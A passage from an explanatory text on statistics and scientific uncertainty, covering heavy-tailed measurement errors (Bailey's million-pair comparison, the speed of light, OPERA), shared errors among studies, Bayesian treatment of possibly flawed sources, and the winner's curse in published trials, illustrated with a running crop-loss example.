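An estimate of 4.6 would be only 1.1 standard deviations from what the reader's prior predicts, and a gap at least that large occurs in about one study in four. The actual estimate is 4.2 standard deviations away, and a gap at least that large occurs once in 45,000 studies. This distance is therefore much more informative than rank, provided the stated errors are right.

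Error estimates can be badly wrong even in careful work. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* describes the 2011 OPERA experiment, which timed neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, on their way from Geneva to a detector in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team put its random error at 6.9 nanoseconds and its systematic error, the kind that repetition does not average out, at 7.4. The combined error was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard errors from the speed of light. Almost no physicist believed it, since it contradicted relativity. The experiment had a loose fibre-optic cable and a drifting clock, and the team had not listed either as a possible error.

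### Comparing a million pairs

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to find out how often stated errors prove too small. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements. The medical results came from Cochrane reviews, and the physics results from standard compilations of particle and nuclear properties. The largest group came from interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated food sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Bailey kept results that their authors later retracted or amended, because a reader at the time would have had to rely on them.

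Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Bailey compared the measurements with each other. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, with values *x* and standard errors *u*, the size of the disagreement is

$$z=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$$

This is the same measure we used for overlapping confidence intervals. Bailey compared over a million pairs of measurements. Ten measurements of one quantity make 45 pairs, so Bailey weighted the pairs to keep the most-measured quantities from dominating the results. If the stated uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5 percent of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

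| Type of measurement | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | *z* above 10 | Value of *z* that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 7.2 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |
| *Normal curve* | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 | 1.96 |
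| *Cauchy curve* | 30% | 13% | 6.3% | 12.8 |

Under the normal curve, about 6 pairs in 10 million would disagree by more than 5. Medical studies disagreed by that much about 35,000 times as often, and the interlaboratory comparisons about 200,000 times as often. Small disagreements were much closer to expectation. In medicine and physics, between 38 and 47 percent of pairs differed by more than 1, compared with 32 percent under the normal curve.

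The Cauchy curve in the last row looks like a bell curve near its centre but is an extreme example of a heavy-tailed distribution. For a Cauchy curve of standard width,

$$P(|z|>5)=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 5\approx 0.13$$

Going from 5 out to 10 only halves the probability under the Cauchy curve, but divides the probability under the normal curve by more than 10 million billion. The real data fell between the two. Bailey got the best fit from Student's *t*, a family of curves ranging from the Cauchy to the normal, and describes most of the fitted curves as "almost Cauchy".

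These frequencies make the ninth crop study much less surprising. Suppose a typical earlier study, with an estimate of 3 percent, also had a standard error of 1. The ninth study would then disagree with it by 4.2 on this scale. Between 2 and 5 percent of the medical pairs disagreed by at least that much, as did between 12 and 23 percent of the interlaboratory pairs. A reader who uses the medical figures should still find the ninth result unusual, but people regularly see results this unusual.

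A large *z* does not show which of the two studies is wrong, or that either is. Medical trials enrol different patients and define outcomes differently, so part of their disagreement is between-study variation. The largest inconsistency in the medical data was over how often two kinds of whooping cough vaccine cause fever. Bailey attributes it to differences in the populations and in how the trials defined and reported minor side effects. Such differences can't explain disagreements over physical constants, which have the same value everywhere, yet measurements of them disagreed more than the medical ones.

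### Where the huge errors come from

Some of the worst disagreements come from simple mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true figure was about 31. Others were harder to trace. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the cause, a faulty assumption about one component of the apparatus.

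The heavy tails can't be explained by researchers understating their errors across the board, because that would widen the bell curve without changing its shape. If every medical study had reported half its true standard error, about 1.2 percent of pairs would disagree by more than 5 reported standard errors, which is not far from the 2.0 percent observed. But fewer than one in a million would disagree by more than 10, and the real figure was about 3 in 1,000. Selective publication alone doesn't explain the tails either. Bailey notes that if errors were normal, researchers would have to discard millions of studies to publish one false result at 5 standard errors. Older, less careful work isn't the main cause, since excluding everything from before 2000 made little difference in most fields.

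Bailey's own explanation is based on how researchers look for mistakes. They change the instrument, the time of day or the subgroup, and see whether the result changes. These checks are more likely to reveal large hidden errors than small ones, but a team can make only a few independent checks, so it occasionally misses a large error. In a simple model of this process, fewer checks produce heavier tails. The model fits well, but it also assumes that hidden errors vary very widely in size before any checks are made. Bailey defends that assumption by analogy with failures in software and power grids, which seems plausible but isn't a direct test.

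Extra care helps somewhat. The tails were much lighter among the six national laboratories that took part most often in comparisons of physical standards, such as mass and length. Bailey estimates that even with this much care, about one result in a thousand will be off by more than 5 standard errors, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same six laboratories measured quantities such as mercury in salmon, their tails were about as heavy as everyone else's. A laboratory's good reputation is therefore some reason to trust its stated error, but not a strong one.

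The pattern also appeared in psychology, where a large project had repeated 100 published studies. Bailey could compare the original result with the repeat in 87 cases. The two results differed by more than 2 in 31 percent of these cases. They differed by more than 5 in two cases, where we would expect none under a normal curve.

### Checking old values against better ones

Comparing pairs of studies doesn't reveal mistakes that both make, so it can understate how far their results are from the truth. Another approach is to wait until someone measures the quantity much more precisely, and then check whether the old intervals contain the new value.

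*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, a reprint of work from 1986) compared old estimates in physics with later, better values. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, for 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent of the better values fell outside the old 98% intervals, where 2 percent should have. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent, about seven times the expected rate.

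In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) extended the method to larger sets of measurements and then to forecasts. Measurements of the neutron's lifetime got steadily closer to the modern value, but their stated errors also shrank, so the misses did not get smaller relative to those errors. Similarly, forecasts of American energy use in 1990 were somewhat closer when made in 1987 than in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, and large misses relative to the range were about as common.

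The forecasts were much worse than the measurements. In 1972 the United Nations made low, medium and high projections of each country's 1985 population. Shlyakhter counted half the distance from low to high as one standard error. This is generous to the forecasters, because it assumes they expected the true figure to fall outside the range about a third of the time. The projections for 31 of 164 countries were still off by ten standard errors or more. The reasons included unexpected migration and politically motivated misreporting.

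Shlyakhter left out those 31 countries and about a quarter of the energy forecasts, then fitted curves to the rest. In these curves, the chance of a miss beyond *x* standard errors falls roughly exponentially as *x* grows, so the tails are heavier than the normal curve's but lighter than those Bailey found. Leaving out those cases probably explains much of the difference from Bailey's results. On the fitted curves, the chance of a miss beyond 5 standard errors is about 2 percent for physical measurements, close to Bailey's figure for particle physics, and about 15 percent for forecasts. If an outlying "study" is really a projection, its stated range is therefore much less trustworthy than a laboratory's.

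### When everyone agrees on the wrong number

A result outside the earlier range counts against the earlier studies as well as the new one. Their range may be too narrow because they all share the same error.

The speed of light is the best-documented case. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces how physicists settled on a value in the 1930s. In 1935, a team published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, based on nearly 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Over the next six years, three measurements using a different technique gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776 ± 4. The true value is about 299,792.5, which exceeds the highest of these measurements by more than three times the spread between them.

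In 1947 a British physicist, Louis Essen, used a new method and got 299,793 ± 9, an outlying result that was almost exactly right. Combining it with Birge's value by the inverse-variance rule would have given only about 299,779 ± 3.7, because Birge's smaller error gave his value five times the weight. More precise measurements over the next three years, including one based on wartime radar, confirmed the higher value.

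Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, list the three leading values for the speed of light that Birge compared in 1929: 299,796, 299,700 and 299,710 km/s. These values differed by far more than the later ones did, but the highest was within 4 km/s of the modern figure, closer than the values physicists later agreed on.

Several teams had gone wrong in the same direction, and in 1957 Birge noted that eight results from four different methods had agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. He explained that a new experiment gives wild answers at first, so the investigator hunts for faults until the answer comes close to the accepted value, and then stops. This can happen without cheating if people look harder for mistakes when an answer is surprising. Bailey found signs of the same habit across physics, where measurements made close together in time agreed better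 than those made far apart, but found no such effect in the medical data.

Teams can also inherit an error from something they all rely on. Henrion and Fischhoff mention Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard errors because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Anyone else who used that value in the same calculation would have made the same mistake. They also describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the cause.

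### How many independent studies are eight worth?

To see how much a shared error matters, suppose each study's total error has variance σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from an error common to all the studies. The shared error then has variance ρσ², each study's own error has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and the correlation between any two estimates is ρ.

Averaging *n* studies divides the variance of their own errors by *n*, but leaves the shared error untouched. The variance of the average is therefore

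$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}{n}$$

If the studies were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be as informative as the ones we have:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight studies with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent studies. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

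The crop reader's allowance for a shared error amounts to a correlation of about 0.47 between the studies' errors, so the reader was already treating the eight studies as equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

We can't confirm or refute this from the estimates alone. Subtracting one study's estimate from another's cancels any error they share, so the spread among the estimates depends only on their separate errors. If all eight teams had missed 6 points of loss because farmers had already cleared the worst plants, the estimates would still run from 1.5 to 4.5.

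If the teams' stated errors include an allowance for systematic error, and the estimates agree much better than those errors imply, the estimates may not be independent, as with the speed of light. But teams can't allow for a shared error they don't know about, and then the spread looks normal. To estimate the correlation, a reader has to find out how the studies were done. It would help to know whether the eight crop teams questioned the same farmers or used the same formula to estimate lost grain from visible damage, and whether anyone has checked that formula by weighing a harvest.

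How surprising it is for a new study to fall outside the earlier range also depends on whether it shares the earlier studies' error. If the ninth study does, all nine are still interchangeable and the chance is still 22 percent. If the errors of the first eight have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and the ninth is just as accurate overall but its error is independent of theirs, the chance is about 44 percent.

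## What if either the new study or the earlier ones could be wrong?

A surprising result is evidence about both the quantity a team measured and how well the team measured it. An estimate of 9 percent makes both a high crop loss and a mistake in the ninth survey more believable. The inverse-variance rule allows only for the higher loss, because it treats the stated errors as correct. A reader who thinks a source might be badly wrong has to give that possibility a probability in the calculation.

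The physicist E. T. Jaynes shows how much difference this makes in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory.

### Telepathy or a trick?

In 1954 the parapsychologists Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman reported that their subject in a card-guessing experiment, Gloria Stewart, had made 9,410 correct guesses out of 37,100. By luck alone, she should have guessed one card in five, or about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Her reported success rate was only 25.4 percent, but that is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

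Suppose the only possible explanations are luck and a telepathic power that raises Stewart's success rate to 25.4 percent. The reported score is then about 10¹³⁶ times more probable under telepathy than under luck. Jaynes gave telepathy a prior probability of only one in ten billion, but its posterior probability is still 0.999..., with more than a hundred nines.

Jaynes still didn't believe it, because there are other explanations. Someone may have kept the records badly, Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and assumes they could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as telepathy could. Let *P* be the prior probability of an explanation and *L* its likelihood, with subscripts for telepathy, luck and deception. Bayes' rule gives

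$$P(\text{telepathy}\mid\text{data})=\frac{P_T L_T}{P_L L_L+P_T L_T+P_D L_D}\approx\frac{P_T}{P_T+P_D}$$

The approximation works because the likelihood under luck is negligible and the other two likelihoods are about equal, so they cancel. The table shows the result if we give deception a prior probability of one in a thousand, which seems generous to the experimenters.

| Explanation | Before the data | After the data |
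|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.999 | practically 0 |
| Deception | 0.001 | 0.9999999 |
| Telepathy | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000001 |

The score rules out luck, and nearly all of luck's probability goes to deception because deception was already much more probable than telepathy. Another 37,100 guesses under the same conditions would not change this. Telepathy also becomes a thousand times more probable in this example, but it is still ten million times less probable than deception. Jaynes slightly overstates the problem when he writes that such data have the opposite effect to the one intended. He notes that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace said much the same about reports of miracles two centuries ago.

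### A source that may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a general model of unreliable sources in 2003. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it answers at random and says "yes" with probability *a*, usually taken as one half. The listener doesn't know which kind of source it is. Let *h* be the listener's probability that a claim is true and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. If the source asserts the claim, the new probabilities are

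$$h'=\frac{h\,[r+(1-r)a]}{h\,[r+(1-r)a]+(1-h)(1-r)a},\qquad r'=\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose the listener gives the claim a 0.3 probability of being true and the source a 0.5 probability of being reliable. After one "yes", belief in the claim rises to 0.56 and trust in the source falls to 0.375. In this model, trust falls whenever the claim's prior probability, *h*, is smaller than the probability that a guesser would assert it, *a*.

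*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the Bovens–Hartmann model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which reliability is a sliding scale from always right, through random, to always wrong. The models differ most clearly when one source contradicts itself. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a listener who hears "yes, no, yes" must conclude that the source is guessing, and returns to their original belief. In Olsson's model, the listener can still regard the source as mostly right.

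Merdes and colleagues tested both models on simulated listeners, who each received ten reports from one source and updated their trust after each report. The sources ranged from always wrong to always right. The listeners who updated their trust were barely more accurate than a listener who kept it fixed at 0.66. None of them could detect a consistent liar, because a listener who starts out mildly trusting can't tell consistent lies from consistent truths.

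Processing all ten reports together avoids some errors of updating one report at a time. But Merdes and colleagues point out that, with this method, the listener's initial trust in the source keeps affecting the conclusion however many reports arrive. They conclude that a listener can't use either model to establish a source's reliability from its reports alone when nobody can check past reports against what happened. A reader of crop studies therefore has to estimate the chance of a serious flaw from other evidence, such as how often similar surveys have turned out to be badly wrong.

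### Giving the ninth study a one-in-ten chance of a flaw

Suppose the reader gives the ninth study a 90 percent chance of being sound, with the standard error of 1 percentage point that the team reported. The reader gives a 10 percent chance to a serious flaw, which would raise the standard deviation of the study's error to 10 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they don't reflect unusual distrust of the study. If all studies were like this, about 9 percent of pairs would disagree by more than 5 standard errors of their difference. In Bailey's data, 2 percent of pairs in medical research and 12 percent in interlaboratory comparisons disagreed by that much.

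If the study is sound, the inverse-variance rule gives a loss of 6 percent, as before. If it is flawed, its variance is 100 instead of 1, so it has a hundredth of the prior's weight and moves the estimate only to 3.06 percent. The reader's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case given the result.

To find those probabilities, we ask how well each case predicted the report. If the study is sound, the predicted result is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1 + 1 = 2, and if it is flawed, the variance is 1 + 100 = 101. The probability that the study is sound, given a reported estimate *x*, is then

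$$w=\frac{0.9\,f_{2}(x)}{0.9\,f_{2}(x)+0.1\,f_{101}(x)}$$

where *f* is the height of the bell curve with the variance in its subscript. At 9 percent, the wide curve is about 950 times as high as the narrow one. The reader began with odds of 9 to 1 that the study was sound, and ends with odds of about 106 to 1 that it was flawed.

| Reported loss (percent) | Estimate if the study is certainly sound | Probability that it is sound, after the report | Estimate with a 10% chance of a flaw |
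|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 96% | 3.96 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88% | 4.32 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 56% | 4.14 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 12% | 3.35 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 0.9% | 3.09 |

The reader's estimate peaks at about 4.35 percent, when the new study reports a loss of about 6.3 percent, and then falls. A reported loss of 9 percent brings it almost back to 3 percent, so the ninth team would have changed this reader's mind more by finding a loss of 6 percent. For reported losses above about 10 percent, the estimate slowly rises again because a flawed study still has a little weight, but a reported loss of 21 percent would bring it only to 3.18 percent.

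### When a higher report must raise the estimate

The estimate could not fall like this if the reader knew that the study's errors were normal with a fixed standard error. Andrews and colleagues proved in 1972 that a higher reported result then always raises the posterior mean, whatever the prior.

To see why, suppose the ninth team had reported 9 percent instead of 7. With a standard error of 1, the likelihood of a true loss θ changes by the factor

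$$\frac{e^{-(9-\theta)^2/2}}{e^{-(7-\theta)^2/2}}=e^{\,2\theta-16}$$

This factor grows with θ, by about 7.4 times for each extra percentage point of loss. The higher report therefore raises the likelihood of every higher loss relative to every lower one, so the posterior has to move up. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves a more general version for any error distribution that is independent of the true value and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. The bell curve meets this condition, but the mixture of sound and flawed studies does not. With the mixture, changing the report from 7 to 9 cuts the likelihood of a true loss of 5 percent by about 93 percent. It cuts the likelihood of a true loss of 3 percent by only 12 percent, because a flawed study of a country with that loss would be nearly as likely to report 9 as 7.

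Such reversals also occur outside textbook examples. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, describes a tax office that tries to infer people's true wealth from what they declare. Some people who declare very little are poor, and others are hiding a great deal. In one dataset Heinsalu cites, people in the lowest tenth of declared wealth had more total wealth than those in the next tenth. Over that range, a tax inspector should raise the estimate of true wealth when the declaration is lower.

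### Doubting the earlier studies instead

Now suppose the reader is certain that the ninth study is sound, but gives the eight earlier studies a 10 percent chance of sharing a large error, with a standard deviation of 10 points. (A curve this wide includes impossible losses below zero, which we ignore for simplicity.) The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the earlier studies less than a 1 percent chance of being as accurate as the reader had thought, and the estimate jumps from 3 to about 8.9.

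A reader who sees a one-in-ten chance that the ninth study is wrong therefore ends up at 3.1, while a reader who sees the same chance that the earlier studies are wrong ends up at 8.9.

A more cautious reader might give each side a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw and treat the two flaws as independent. There are then four possibilities.

| Earlier studies | Ninth study | Probability after a report of 9 | Estimated loss (percent) |
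|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Flawed | 48% | 3.1 |
| Flawed | Sound | 48% | 8.9 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 4% | 6.0 |
| Sound | Sound | 0.5% | 6.0 |

This reader's mean is 6, the same as under the inverse-variance rule, but less than 4 percent of the probability now falls in the gap between the prior's interval and the ninth study's, compared with 86 percent under that rule. The loss is probably near 3 or near 9, not near the mean.

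The balance between the two clusters depends on a simple ratio. If *p* is the chance that the ninth study is flawed and *q* the chance that the earlier ones share a large error, both judged before the result came out, then

$$\frac{P(\text{earlier studies flawed, ninth sound})}{P(\text{earlier studies sound, ninth flawed})}=\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

The ratio is this simple because both sources have the same spread when they are sound and the same wider spread when they are flawed. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 1 percent, the cluster near 3 has 90 percent of the probability and the cluster near 9 has 8 percent.

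### Which side gives way

Statisticians, starting with Dawid and O'Hagan in the 1970s, have studied the same problem using heavy-tailed distributions, without dividing studies into sound and flawed ones. In the simplest case of one prior and one observation, the source with the lighter tails increasingly determines the conclusion as the conflict grows, because a huge error is more likely to have come from the other source. If both have equally heavy tails, neither source overrides the other, and belief can split into two clusters, as it did for the cautious reader.

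Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, illustrates the effect with 20 data points scattered around a straight line. As Gagnon moves the last point further up, the line fitted with normal errors tilts to follow it, but a line fitted with heavy-tailed Student's *t* errors does not. The heavy-tailed fit loses some precision when the data contain no outliers.

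The Student's *t* method still gives the outlier some influence. O'Hagan and Pericchi distinguish between rejecting a source wholly and rejecting it partially, and Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, measure the influence that remains after a partial rejection. They use a similar set of 20 points and a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). With one point infinitely far away, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is 0.045, compared with 0.038 if they delete the point. With ten degrees of freedom, the figures are 0.072 and 0.040. The method has to estimate the typical size of an error from the same data, so an outlier makes all the data look less precise even when it hardly moves the line.

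A heavy-tailed prior can give way to the data in the same way if it is not too narrow. Gagnon shows that a Student's *t* prior does so when it is merely centred in the wrong place, but not when it is also extremely narrow. This is a problem for a literature like the one on the speed of light, where several teams agreed closely on the wrong value. A prior built from the scatter of their results would have been far too narrow, and heavy tails alone might not have corrected it.

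### What a second study at 9 is worth

A reader whose belief is split between a loss near 3 percent and one near 9 percent needs evidence that distinguishes them. Suppose a tenth study also reports a loss of 9 percent with a standard error of 1, and has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, unrelated to any flaw in the ninth study. The probability that the true loss is near 9 percent then rises from 48 percent to about 99 percent.

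If the true loss is near 3 percent, the tenth study must be flawed too, and the reader gave that only one chance in ten. The two flawed studies must also have reached nearly the same wrong answer. With errors as large as 10 points, two independently flawed studies would agree to within a percentage point only about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for two sound ones. Together, these two improbabilities change even odds to roughly 80 to 1 against a true loss near 3 percent. If the tenth study had reported 3 percent instead, the probability of a true loss near 3 percent would have risen to about 99 percent.

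But if the tenth study shares the ninth's possible flaw, such as a formula that overstates how much grain is lost to visible damage, the reader's belief stays split at about 48 percent on each side, no matter how many fields the tenth team visits.

Even if the tenth study were much smaller, with a standard error of 2, it would raise the probability of the cluster near 9 to about 95 percent, provided its flaws were independent. Paying for a team to weigh the harvest in a few fields would therefore tell the reader more than paying for a larger repeat of the ninth survey with the same formula.

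### How people respond to a run of surprising reports

The Bovens–Hartmann model predicts a similar effect for trust. In the earlier example, one unlikely report lowered trust in the source from 0.5 to 0.375. If a second independent source makes the same claim, trust in the original source recovers to 0.53, and a third raises it to 0.61. Belief in the claim rises from 0.3 to 0.56 after the first report, 0.79 after the second and 0.92 after the third. Trust in the original source recovers because the other reports make its surprising claim more likely to be true.

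Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. They asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months, and how reliable economists were. On average, participants gave the crash a 32 percent chance and rated economists' reliability at 60 out of 100. They then read, one after another, statements by three economists, all certain that a crash was coming.

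After the first economist's statement, participants thought a crash was more likely and trusted that economist less. Their trust in that economist then rose as the other two agreed. In a second scenario, three biologists made a prediction about salmon numbers that participants already thought likely, and trust hardly changed.

Participants then learned that all three economists had attended the same school and used the same theories. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell more if the school had a poor reputation. In a second experiment, another 100 people were not told how good the schools were. Both ratings still fell among those who learned that the economists had gone to the same school, but not among those told they had gone to different ones. However, a direct comparison of the two groups' belief in the crash was inconclusive.

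The experiments show that people's trust and belief can move in the directions the model predicts, but they don't test whether people change their minds by the right amount. Madsen and colleagues also told participants that the experts shared a background, whereas readers of scientific studies often have to find that out for themselves.

### Is this an excuse to ignore bad news?

One objection is that anyone who dislikes a result can now dismiss it by suspecting a flaw, and even a small suspicion changes the estimate a lot. After a report of 9, the estimate is 6 if the reader trusts every study. If the reader doubts only the ninth study, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw lowers the estimate to about 4.6, and a 1 percent chance lowers it to about 3.3. An official who did not want to pay for grain storage could easily find a reason for that much doubt.

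The best protection is to estimate the chance of a flaw before seeing the result, judging only by how the team did the work. A reader who already knows the result can ask how likely a flaw would have seemed if the same survey had reported 3 percent. This adapts a method that Jaynes credits to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested imagining data and asking how one would respond to them in order to find out what one already believes.

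Setting the chance of a flaw before seeing the study's result also prevents double counting. The calculation already lowers trust in a study whose result is far from the prior. A reader who raises the chance of a flaw from 10 to 50 percent before doing the calculation, because a result of 9 looks absurd, counts the same surprise against the study twice.

The same scrutiny applies to the earlier studies. An official who stays at 3 because surveys often go wrong is assuming that the eight earlier surveys are much less likely to share a serious error than the ninth is to contain one. That assumption might be reasonable if the eight teams used several different methods, but it is hard to defend if they all relied on what farmers told them.

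Honest readers who follow these rules may still disagree about the right figure. Salisbury, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how GiveWell adjusts study results. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10 percent a year. GiveWell cuts that effect by 87 percent, because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large given the modest effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. It takes the results for a malaria drug programme more or less at face value, because several well-conducted trials roughly agree. Salisbury admits that GiveWell does not know whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, since it rarely learns the true effects. But it publishes the adjustments and its reasons for them, so critics can see where they disagree.

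Even reasonable doubt can lead people to reject something true. Jaynes gives the example of meteorites, which educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed as folklore. They changed their minds after stones fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803 and scientists could examine the fragments.

Jaynes had a similar experience when he and a colleague developed a new way to analyse signals from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules. Their method improved the resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers did not believe them. Jaynes thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50 percent improvement. They won over the doubters by giving away their computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on any data they chose.

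The ninth crop team could do something similar by publishing its field records and inviting a rival team to recount the diseased plants. Suppose this check found nothing wrong and lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the reader still gave the earlier studies a 10 percent chance of a large shared error, the check alone would raise the probability of the cluster near 9 from 48 to 90 percent.

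## Why are striking published results usually too large?

A published estimate can be too large even when the researchers made no mistake. Readers mostly hear about results that were large or statistically significant, and random error that inflates an estimate makes it more likely to be both. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

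### A spray that works a little

Suppose a new spray reduces the harvest lost to the crop disease by 1 percentage point. A thousand teams each test it in a small field trial with a standard error of 1 point. Some find no benefit, many find a reduction of 1 or 2 points, and a few find 3. The 1,000 estimates average very close to 1, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

Now suppose journals publish only statistically significant results. To be published, a team has to report a change of at least 1.96 points, nearly twice the true benefit. About 170 of the 1,000 teams do so, and their estimates average 2.5 points in size. None of the published estimates is close to the truth, although every team did its work correctly.

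A study's *power* is its chance of reaching statistical significance for a given true effect. These trials have a power of 17 percent. The table shows what happens if the teams use smaller or larger trials.

| Size of trial | Standard error (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (truth = 1) | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many plots | 2 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
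| Original | 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| Four times as many plots | 0.5 | 52% | 1.4 | practically 0 |
| Nine times as many plots | 0.33 | 85% | 1.1 | practically 0 |

Van Zwet and Cator prove that the factor by which significant results overestimate the truth always falls as power rises. The factor increases when the threshold for significance is stricter, so the popular proposal to demand stronger evidence before publishing could make published estimates more exaggerated.

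The distortion can be much worse than in the spray trials. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Gelman and the statistician John Carlin's simulation of a study with 6 percent power. The study's significant results were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24 percent had the wrong sign.

The guide also describes how an inflated result can make the next study too small. A small trial finds that a drug cuts the death rate to 0.65 times its usual level, and the researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this. But the drug actually cuts the rate only to 0.92 times its usual level. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the effect (measured on a logarithmic scale), so the second trial should have been roughly 27 times larger. With only 500 patients, it finds no significant effect, and people conclude that the first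 result failed to replicate.

### Why an unbiased estimate still needs shrinking

A method is unbiased if the estimates of many teams using it to measure the same fixed true value would be right on average. But a reader has only one estimate, and has to judge which of many possible true values is the right one.

Suppose the true effects of sprays follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the trials' standard error. By the inverse-variance rule, sprays with an estimated benefit of 2.5 points have an average true benefit of 1.25. Van Zwet and Cator point out that shrinking estimates this way reduces bias for someone who looks only at interesting results, although people usually think of shrinkage as accepting some bias in return for less random error.

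A reader who has the right prior does not need a second correction for the journals' selection, because the journal's decision depended only on the reported estimate, which the reader already knows. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to earlier work by Dawid and Senn. The right prior is hard to find because the studies one would use to build it have been through the same selection.

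### The power of 23,551 medical trials

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated how large the winner's curse is in medicine. They took the main result of each of 23,551 randomized trials in the Cochrane database, slightly fewer than the 23,747 in their 2020 preprint.

Nobody knows the true effects in these trials, but the distribution of their sizes relative to the standard errors can be estimated. The researchers divided each estimate by its standard error to get a *z-value*. If the estimate is unbiased and its error is normal, the z-value equals the true effect divided by the standard error (the *signal-to-noise ratio*) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Since the amount of noise is known, the researchers could fit a curve to all the z-values and subtract the noise, leaving the distribution of signal-to-noise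 ratios. That distribution also gives the distribution of power.

The median power was 13 percent, and about 88 percent of trials had less than the 80 percent that researchers usually aim for. A team typically chooses a sample large enough to detect a benefit that would matter to patients, but most treatments turn out to have a smaller effect. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn do not conclude that the researchers planned their trials badly.

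They report that a trial with the median power overestimates the effect by a factor of about 3 on average if it reaches significance. A reader can't apply that figure directly, because the power of a particular trial depends on the unknown true effect. Their second figure is more useful because it is based on the observed z-value. When a result is just significant, with a z-value of 1.96, the median overestimate is a factor of 1.7.

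Stronger results should shrink much less. Under the fitted distribution, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero should shrink by about 37 percent, one 5 standard errors away by about 15 percent, and one 10 standard errors away by only 3 percent. This is because the distribution's heavy tail allows for a few treatments with very clear effects.

*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) turns the same data into a guide for readers. The p-values in the table are for the hypothesis of no effect.

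| P-value | Median overestimate (factor) | A quarter of trials exceed the truth by at least | Chance that an exact repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 3.51 | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 2.81 | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 48% |
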